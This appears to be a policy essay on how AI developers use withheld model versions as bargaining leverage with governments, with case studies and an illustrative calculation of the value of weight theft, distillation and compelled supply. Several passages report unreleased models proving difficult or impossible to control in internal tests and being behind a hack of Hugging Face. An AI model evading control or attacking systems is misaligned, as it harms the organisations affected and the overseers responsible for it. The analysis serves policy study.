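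These figures probably exaggerate how fast a copy of the weights falls behind newer versions. The holder of a copy can fine-tune the model or improve the software that lets it act as an agent, using tools and working through long tasks. Other tests show smaller gains. The table compares the scores of two successive versions of Anthropic's best models with the highest score Anthropic lists for a competitor.

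| Test | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Best competitor listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 20.8% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 81.5% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Finding known software flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | 78.3% | 89.6% | None |

The scores for software flaws are for Mythos, and the rest are for Fable. Anthropic chose which tests to publish, so those tests may favour its newest model.

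Someone with a copy of Fable 5.1 would have lost little on ordinary computer use by going without Fable 5.2. On freelance projects, the best alternative would have been GPT-6 Astra, which scored 20.5 percentage points lower than Fable 5.2. On business workflows, they would have lost nothing, because Google's model scored higher than Fable 5.2.

Even a modest difference between versions can matter in security work. If Mythos 5.2 finds everything that 5.1 does, a defender with 5.1 would miss about 11 in every 100 of the test's flaws that an attacker with 5.2 could find. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, with two versions in between, so each of the first three was its newest Mythos model for a little over two months on average.

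### How the same progress helps others catch up

Much of this improvement comes from better training methods, which let developers get more from the same computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) later estimated the gain at about sixfold a year.

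If a training run costs $200 million today and the price of computing stays the same, matching the resulting model two years later would cost about $25 million on the first estimate and $5.6 million on the second. The original developer can spend the savings on a better model, which leaves a government's copy further behind. But competitors can also build a model as good as the copy for much less, and some may publish the weights. A government that never had a copy could then get much the same abilities for free.

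Competitors may not get these gains immediately, since leading developers keep many of their methods secret, but they can still get them quickly. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, 38 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. K3 had largely caught up with Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If that is right, a government denied Fable 5 by Anthropic would have waited less than six weeks for a comparable model, provided it was willing to use a Chinese one.

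### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Developers have withheld models mostly for reasons other than bargaining. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities that the best human specialists would struggle to find, and write code to exploit them. OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies.

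Safety is the best explanation for the restriction. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer abilities like these to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards, and released Fable 5 two months later. Simon Willison, who had run the leaked Llama on his laptop, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Anthropic also briefed senior US officials before anyone outside the company had access, and later offered the model to government partners, which it would hardly have done if it were holding the model back to win concessions from the government.

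The restriction may still have helped Anthropic politically. One administration official accused the company of using "fear tactics" about hacking to win friends in government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic also earned money from the model despite the restriction, charging customers more than twice as much per token as it did for Fable 5.

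With Fable 5, Anthropic found a way to withhold particular abilities rather than a whole model. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A developer could therefore give a government the newest model for most of its work and an older one for hacking, but only while the developer controls the servers.

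A new model also gives a developer a chance to change its terms. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, even if they used the models through another company. It later introduced a way to monitor use without having to store customers' data itself, and tried to relax some safeguards after customers complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Demand for the new models gave Anthropic some power over the terms, but its need for customers limited that power.

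### Regional bans on China

OpenAI has never officially offered its services in mainland China, but developers there used its API until July 2024, when the company began blocking traffic from places it doesn't support. It gave little explanation. Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, quickly offered to help OpenAI's customers switch.

Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported countries such as China, even if the company itself operates elsewhere, as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore does. Anthropic said such companies might have to share data with Chinese intelligence services and could use Claude to support China's military or train competing models.

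Anthropic's motive appears to have been mainly national security, with some commercial benefit from denying its models to competitors. Anthropic was probably not bargaining, since it did not ask the Chinese government for anything in return for access. Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. Chinese companies could still reach Claude through false accounts and resellers, as the later distillation campaigns showed.

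### Meta's exclusion of the European Union

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text, in the European Union because European regulation was too unpredictable. The main problem was privacy law. Meta wanted to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and the Irish regulator had asked it to wait.

The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. They could still use products that other companies had built with those models, and license the text-only versions. Llama 4 had a similar exclusion in 2025.

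Meta gave regulation as its reason, but this case is closer to bargaining than the others. Meta also signed an open letter in September 2024 asking European regulators for quicker and more consistent decisions on the use of data to train AI. The exclusion showed regulators what Europe might lose if they didn't agree.

Meta had little leverage because it was publishing the weights everywhere else. Its licence had not stopped the Chinese military researchers, and it could not stop a determined European user either. A large European company would probably comply with the licence, but it could choose another open-weight model.

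### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also decide not to offer a model to anyone. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff used both models heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2 and that it regularly trains exploratory versions for its own research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The motive was research, which is closer to commerce than to safety or bargaining.

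By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to keep future frontier models internal for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

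OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An internal model can still cause harm outside the company, and Mills reports that unreleased models were behind a hack of Hugging Face.

An internal model gives a developer a different kind of advantage in a dispute. Its staff can use the model to build the next one, which may increase the company's lead, and a government may not know how far behind its own copy is. The developer can't easily use that lead as a threat without showing what the model can do, though published results could reveal some of the model's abilities anyway.

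Keeping the best models internal could also make a dispute worse. A government that can't buy a model at any price has more reason to steal it or to order the company to hand it over. Some people think developers could compromise by keeping their best models and giving outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as mathematics or business software. A government would then depend on the developer for each use.

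### Why US agencies wanted Mythos

Parts of the US government wanted Mythos Preview while the Pentagon was trying to exclude Anthropic. By mid-April 2026, agencies were asking the White House Office of Management and Budget whether they could use the model. Mythos could help the Treasury and the Department of Energy find weaknesses in the financial system and the electricity grid, which they help protect. One administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models. On 17 April Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss Mythos.

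Two days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency already had the model. Two sources said the NSA was using it, and one said other parts of the Pentagon were too. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was working on guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt new Anthropic models.

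The NSA's use of the new model is the strongest evidence that such a model can be valuable enough to divide a government, because the agency belongs to the department that was calling Anthropic a security risk. It also suggests that older versions of Claude, which US intelligence agencies had used since 2024, weren't enough for this work.

The interest from civilian agencies is weaker evidence. On 26 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had suspended the president's ban, so these agencies were not necessarily defying anyone. Most also had no need for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so they had no objection to Anthropic's terms.

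Anthropic didn't try to force the Pentagon to give way by withholding Mythos, so none of this shows that it could have. It was offering the model to government partners, and there is no public evidence that it asked for the designation to end in return. An official said in April that talks were progressing with the White House but not with the Pentagon, which went on defending the exclusion until an appeals court upheld it in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

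### Competitors, lost sales and legal orders

A refusal has little force if another developer will supply a similar model. Hours after the Pentagon cut Anthropic off in February, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). One of Anthropic's partners, which had a contract with it worth millions of dollars a year, also switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. A developer has more leverage when its model is clearly ahead at something the government needs, as Mythos seems to have been in April, but this advantage may last only until a competitor's next release.

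Withholding a model also costs the developer revenue, and the model loses value in the meantime. In June 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. By November it was selling the better Fable 5.2 for 20% less. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back for those five months, it would have missed the period when the model was worth most.

A developer loses less revenue by refusing a single government than by refusing the public, but that government can increase the loss by threatening the developer's other sales, as the Pentagon did with its designation. Even a developer that withholds a model for safety reasons comes under commercial pressure. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills they feared executives would put profits first.

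A government may also try to override the developer's refusal with a law like the Defense Production Act. If the government instead blocks a model with export controls, as the US did in June 2026, the developer loses sales whether or not it wanted to withhold the model.

### The White House's role in early access

The developer may not get to choose who receives a new model first. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol to customers it had approved. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

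In July CNBC reported that the administration was going further and dictating which organisations could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter. One person said that Gold Eagle, a new government programme for finding and repairing software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving access. Anthropic and OpenAI would then need its permission to add partners to Project Glasswing and to Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent.

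A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official said that companies took part in testing voluntarily and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The evidence that the White House has influence is stronger than the evidence that it has a formal power. OpenAI publicly confirmed that it had limited GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The claims about Gold Eagle come from anonymous sources. Quartz (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relied on CNBC's account, so they don't confirm it independently. The denial could also be literally true, since a company that is free to refuse may still agree after seeing the government take Anthropic's models offline the month before.

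On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or who counted as a "trusted partner" with early access. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes how decisions about access are moving out of open politics and becoming a matter of national security.

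These arrangements weaken a developer's ability to use its next model as leverage against the US government. Officials who have tested a model can better judge whether it is worth a concession, although testing could also make them want it more. If the White House controls the list of partners, the developer can't freely offer early access to a friendlier government or to a company whose support it wants. Testing a model for 30 days still doesn't give the Pentagon a copy to use in its operations, so the developer could take part in the reviews and refuse a military contract.

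Politics also limits the White House's influence. In June David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He called Kimi K3 "concerning" when it appeared three weeks later, and argued that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules. When the White House delays an American model, foreign customers have more time to adopt a Chinese one that they can download and keep.

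## Comparing a state's options with a worked example

Foreign mining and oil companies faced a similar problem long before AI. Once they had built something valuable in a country, its government could take it, and their best protection was often what they had not yet supplied. Research on those disputes helps to work out what a copy of a model is worth to a state and how much a developer can demand for the next version.

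### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Before a company builds a copper mine, it can choose between several countries, so a government that wants the mine has to offer good terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, so the government can raise taxes, demand a share of the ownership or take the whole business. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that local firms may also learn the technology, which makes the foreign company easier to replace.

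A company is in a stronger position if it still has something the government wants. Eden and colleagues say that a steady supply of new technology, new products or access to export markets can stop the bargain from obsolescing. Vernon himself thought that companies regained their early advantage when an industry's technology became more demanding. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) says this happened in oil, where deep-water drilling gave foreign companies back part of the power they had lost.

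### What studies of expropriation found

Between 1960 and 1976, when expropriation was at its height, governments in 76 developing countries made at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms give up ownership. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites this count and reports that the firms made up only 4.4% of the value of foreign-owned business in those countries.

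Vernon's pattern fits natural resources best. In 1971 Chile nationalised the mines of two American copper companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied oil nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

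In manufacturing, by contrast, Kobrin found no built-in tendency for bargaining power to shift to the host government over time. The study covered 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Governments could gain power where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied into a global business. Where the technology kept changing, power shifted to the government very slowly, and sometimes it shifted to the company instead.

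Foreign carmakers in Mexico are an example of companies gaining power over a state. The government was strongest when the carmakers wanted to enter Mexico. It became weaker once local suppliers and dealers depended on them, and the promise of more technology gave it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Something similar happened when American defence contractors built Claude into their products.

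Thomas and Worrall are less optimistic about manufacturers. In their model, no court can enforce the government's agreement with the company, so the government keeps to it only while the future gains are worth more than the output it could seize today. The company therefore invests little at first and more later, and the government's share of the returns grows over time. They think this tendency applies to manufacturing too, unless something strong works against it. But their model assumes that technology never changes, so it doesn't contradict Kobrin's finding about industries with changing technology.

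There is also evidence that companies deliberately hold back investment. Chemical companies split investments into stages, even when this was inefficient, so that they would have something new to offer when a government put pressure on them. Imperial Oil did much the same with a Canadian tar sands project, which it cancelled in 1981 and later resumed in six stages.

### From mines to model weights

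The developer can't take back a delivered copy of a model, just as a company can't take back a finished mine. Each future release gives the developer something new to bargain with, as the later stages did in the tar sands project.

The comparison has limits. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) points out that oil companies signed contracts with governments to get at oil in the ground, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. A government that seized an oil field had oil for decades, but a copied model goes out of date. Most of the expropriation research is also about foreign companies in developing countries. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic faced its own government, which it can't escape by investing somewhere else.

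### A calculation with illustrative numbers

All numbers in this example are illustrative. A state values access to a developer's newest model at 10 units a month and plans 36 months ahead, so continued access is worth 360 units. A unit could be money, staff time or anything else the state cares about.

A held copy is also worth 10 a month at first, because on that day it is the newest version. Its value then falls steadily as newer models appear. The half-life is the number of months it takes to lose half its value:

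value of a copy = 10 × (half-life ÷ 0.693) × (1 − 2^(−36 ÷ half-life))

The figure 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, used because the value falls smoothly and not in monthly steps. With a half-life of 6 months, the copy's value halves six times in three years, and its total value over that period is 10 × 8.66 × (1 − 1/64), or about 85. With a half-life of 12 months, the total is about 151.

A theft may fail, and it costs money either way:

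value of theft = chance of success × value of a copy − cost

If the chance is 0.3 and the cost is 20, theft is worth about 6 with the shorter half-life and 25 with the longer one. The table compares these values with those of the state's other options.

| Option | Illustrative assumptions | Value, 6-month half-life | Value, 12-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 10 a month, before subtracting concessions | 360 | 360 |
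| Buying elsewhere | 8 a month after a six-month changeover that costs 20 | 220 | 220 |
| Compelled supply of every new version | 50% chance of winning in court, cost of 10 | 170 | 170 |
| Keeping a copy already delivered | No cost | 85 | 151 |
| Distillation, done once | Student worth 60% of the original, cost of 15 | 36 | 76 |
| Compelled handover of one version | 50% chance of winning in court, cost of 10 | 33 | 66 |
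| Theft | 30% chance of success, cost of 20 | 6 | 25 |
| Keeping a platform's seized code | Platform worth 10 a month with all its users, 5% of whom move | 1 to 18 | 1 to 18 |

The platform's code is worth 18 if its value is proportional to the number of users, and about 1 if it depends on the number of pairs of users. Either way, the state gets far less than from a copy of a model's weights. The state would lose at least 15 units by stealing the code at the same cost and odds as the weights.

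The attractive value of 170 for compelled supply of every version depends on the company continuing to produce leading models under orders. If its models stopped improving, each new version would be worth no more than the old one, and the value would drop to 33 with the shorter half-life. In jhallard's scenario, where the company slows down and loses staff, the value would be between the two.

Distillation is worth more if the state can repeat it. A new student every six months would raise its value from 36 to 66, even after subtracting the cost of 15 six times. But the developer could stop this by cutting off access.

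The half-life matters a great deal for a held copy but not for continued supply. Jhallard expects a model to fall behind the best closed models within three months and possibly behind what hobbyists can run at home within a year. This suggests a short half-life for competitive work but doesn't establish its exact length, since a model can still be very useful when it is no longer the best.

### When theft beats agreement

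Theft beats agreement most clearly when the developer refuses to supply the state on any terms, because agreement is then worth nothing and theft is still worth 6 units. A foreign rival may be in this position, and it usually can't compel the developer either. With these numbers, it would still prefer distillation, at 36 units, unless the developer had found a way to block it.

Excessive concessions can have the same effect. The agreement is worth 360 minus whatever the state gives up to get it, including the price and any limits on use. With a 6-month half-life, the state does better by:

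- buying elsewhere if the concessions cost more than 140
- distilling the model if they cost more than 324
- stealing the weights if they cost more than 354

A state with all these options would turn to a competitor long before theft became attractive. Theft is a state's best option only if it can't buy a comparable model, compel supply or distil the developer's model, or if it objects so strongly to the developer's terms that an agreement is worth almost nothing to it.

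Theft is only narrowly profitable, so moderate improvements in security can make it unprofitable. With a 6-month half-life, the state needs at least a 23% chance of success to break even. If better security cut that chance from 30% to 20%, the state would lose about 3 units by attempting theft. With a 12-month half-life, it would still gain about 10 units. A developer whose models stay useful for longer therefore needs stronger protection.

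Slowing the theft also helps. If limits on outgoing data made the theft take six months, the copy would be worth 5 units a month when the state got it, and about 42 units over the remaining 30 months. After accounting for the chance of failure and costs, the state would lose about 7 units.

Theft becomes more tempting as models become more useful. If the newest model were worth 20 a month instead of 10 and theft cost the same, the value of theft would rise from 6 to 31. This is consistent with the finding by Guriev and colleagues that governments seized oil companies more often when oil prices were high.

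### When withholding fails

A developer can't get more for continued supply than the state would lose by going without it. The next table shows the most the state would concede, including the price it pays, depending on its alternatives.

| What the state has | Largest concession, 6-month half-life | Largest concession, 12-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| No copy and no comparable competitor | 360 | 360 |
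| A held copy | 275 | 209 |
| A comparable competitor | 140 | 140 |
| A held copy and a comparable competitor | 97 | 89 |

Holding a copy of the weights therefore weakens the developer's leverage but doesn't eliminate it. With the shorter half-life, the developer can still demand about three-quarters of the full value. A good competitor reduces its leverage much more than a copy does.

When the state has a competitor to turn to, it needs the copy mainly for the six-month changeover, when the old model still provides 43 of the 60 units that continued supply would have given. After that, the competitor's model is better, and the copy adds nothing. The Pentagon wanted something close to this when it gave itself 180 days to replace Claude. Theft makes little sense for a state with a good competitor available, because a stolen copy would add at most 43 units, and a 30% chance of getting them doesn't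 justify losing 20.

Withholding also works badly in a short dispute. A state with a copy would lose only 17 units in the first six months, while one that relied on the developer's servers would lose all 60. A developer that needs a settlement within weeks, such as one about to sell shares, may have to give in before the state feels much pressure.

If both sides expect no renewal, the developer's leverage shrinks as the contract nears its end. With 36 months left, a state that always holds the latest copy would concede up to 7.6 units a month to keep receiving new versions. With six months left, it would concede at most 2.8, because its copy would still be quite good when the contract ended. Thomas and Worrall reach a more extreme result for foreign investment. If the final period were known, the government would certainly expropriate in that period, and a company that expected this would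 never invest. A developer can avoid part of this problem by leaving the length of the relationship open.

The value of a competitor's model depends heavily on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe tests of Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

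A state that values partial progress might rate K3 at 6 units a month, so switching to it would be worth 160. A state that needs complete attacks might rate it at 1.5, so switching would be worth 25. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so a customer using the ordinary commercial versions might see a smaller difference. K3 was much closer to the American models on general tasks, so withholding a model for office work would probably have achieved little.

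### What the calculation leaves out

A copy keeps its value for some uses. If a tax office used the model only to sort letters, a copy could be worth the full 360, and the office would lose nothing if the developer withheld newer versions. Theft would be worth 88. Governments usually have a mix of tasks. If half the value came from tasks like letter sorting and the other half declined with a 6-month half-life, the copy would be worth about 223, and the state would concede at most 137 for new versions.

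The estimated value of theft also leaves out retaliation. A state that already has a good agreement could lose it if caught stealing. If the agreement were worth 200 after concessions and the state had a 50% chance of being caught and cut off, the expected loss would be 100, far more than it could gain from the theft.

Retaliation can also make matters worse. In 1962 Sri Lanka nationalised the fuel distribution facilities of several American oil companies, and the following year the US suspended aid. According to Thomas and Worrall, Sri Lanka then took over almost all the remaining fuel distributors because it had already lost the aid. A developer that cuts off a state completely after one breach may likewise have nothing left to threaten it with.

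A state's reputation matters for similar reasons. Other developers may refuse to install their models on the systems of a government that has seized a model, or may offer it only older versions. These losses would continue beyond 36 months, so the table makes compelled supply and theft look better than they are.

Developers have reputations to protect as well. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS. The US deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems. They had other military and industrial reasons, but Woodward and Rogoyski think the possibility of losing access was reason enough. A developer that wins one dispute by withholding a model may therefore lose future customers, including some it never threatened.

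Building an alternative to frontier AI would be harder than the GPS comparison suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and say that two countries control about 90% of the computing power. For most states, buying elsewhere would mean depending on another American or Chinese supplier. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* notes that products sold as "sovereign" AI often rearrange this dependence without ending it. If the second supplier also stopped service after a year, the purchase in the table would be worth 76 instead of 220. Downloading an open-weight model avoids that risk for the current version, but China could restrict its companies' future releases.

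The calculation treats the developers as independent, but their decisions affect one another. If they all insisted on the same limits, the state couldn't avoid those limits by changing supplier. If the state punished the first developer to refuse, others might accept the state's terms to win the business. Jhallard expects a government to favour a willing competitor with chips, electricity and easier visas for its staff, which could make buying elsewhere more valuable over time. But he thinks a company with such support might lose the competitive pressure that kept it improving.

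The example's largest omission may be the value of a stolen copy for AI research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Suppose the stolen model helped a state's own researchers build new models worth 5 units a month from the second year onwards. A successful theft would then yield about 185 units instead of 85, and the expected value of attempting it would rise from 6 to 35. That is still far below the 360 units from continued supply, but about the same as the value of a single round of distillation. The state would also need enough chips and skilled researchers to use the model this way, and a state that had both might have caught up without stealing anything.
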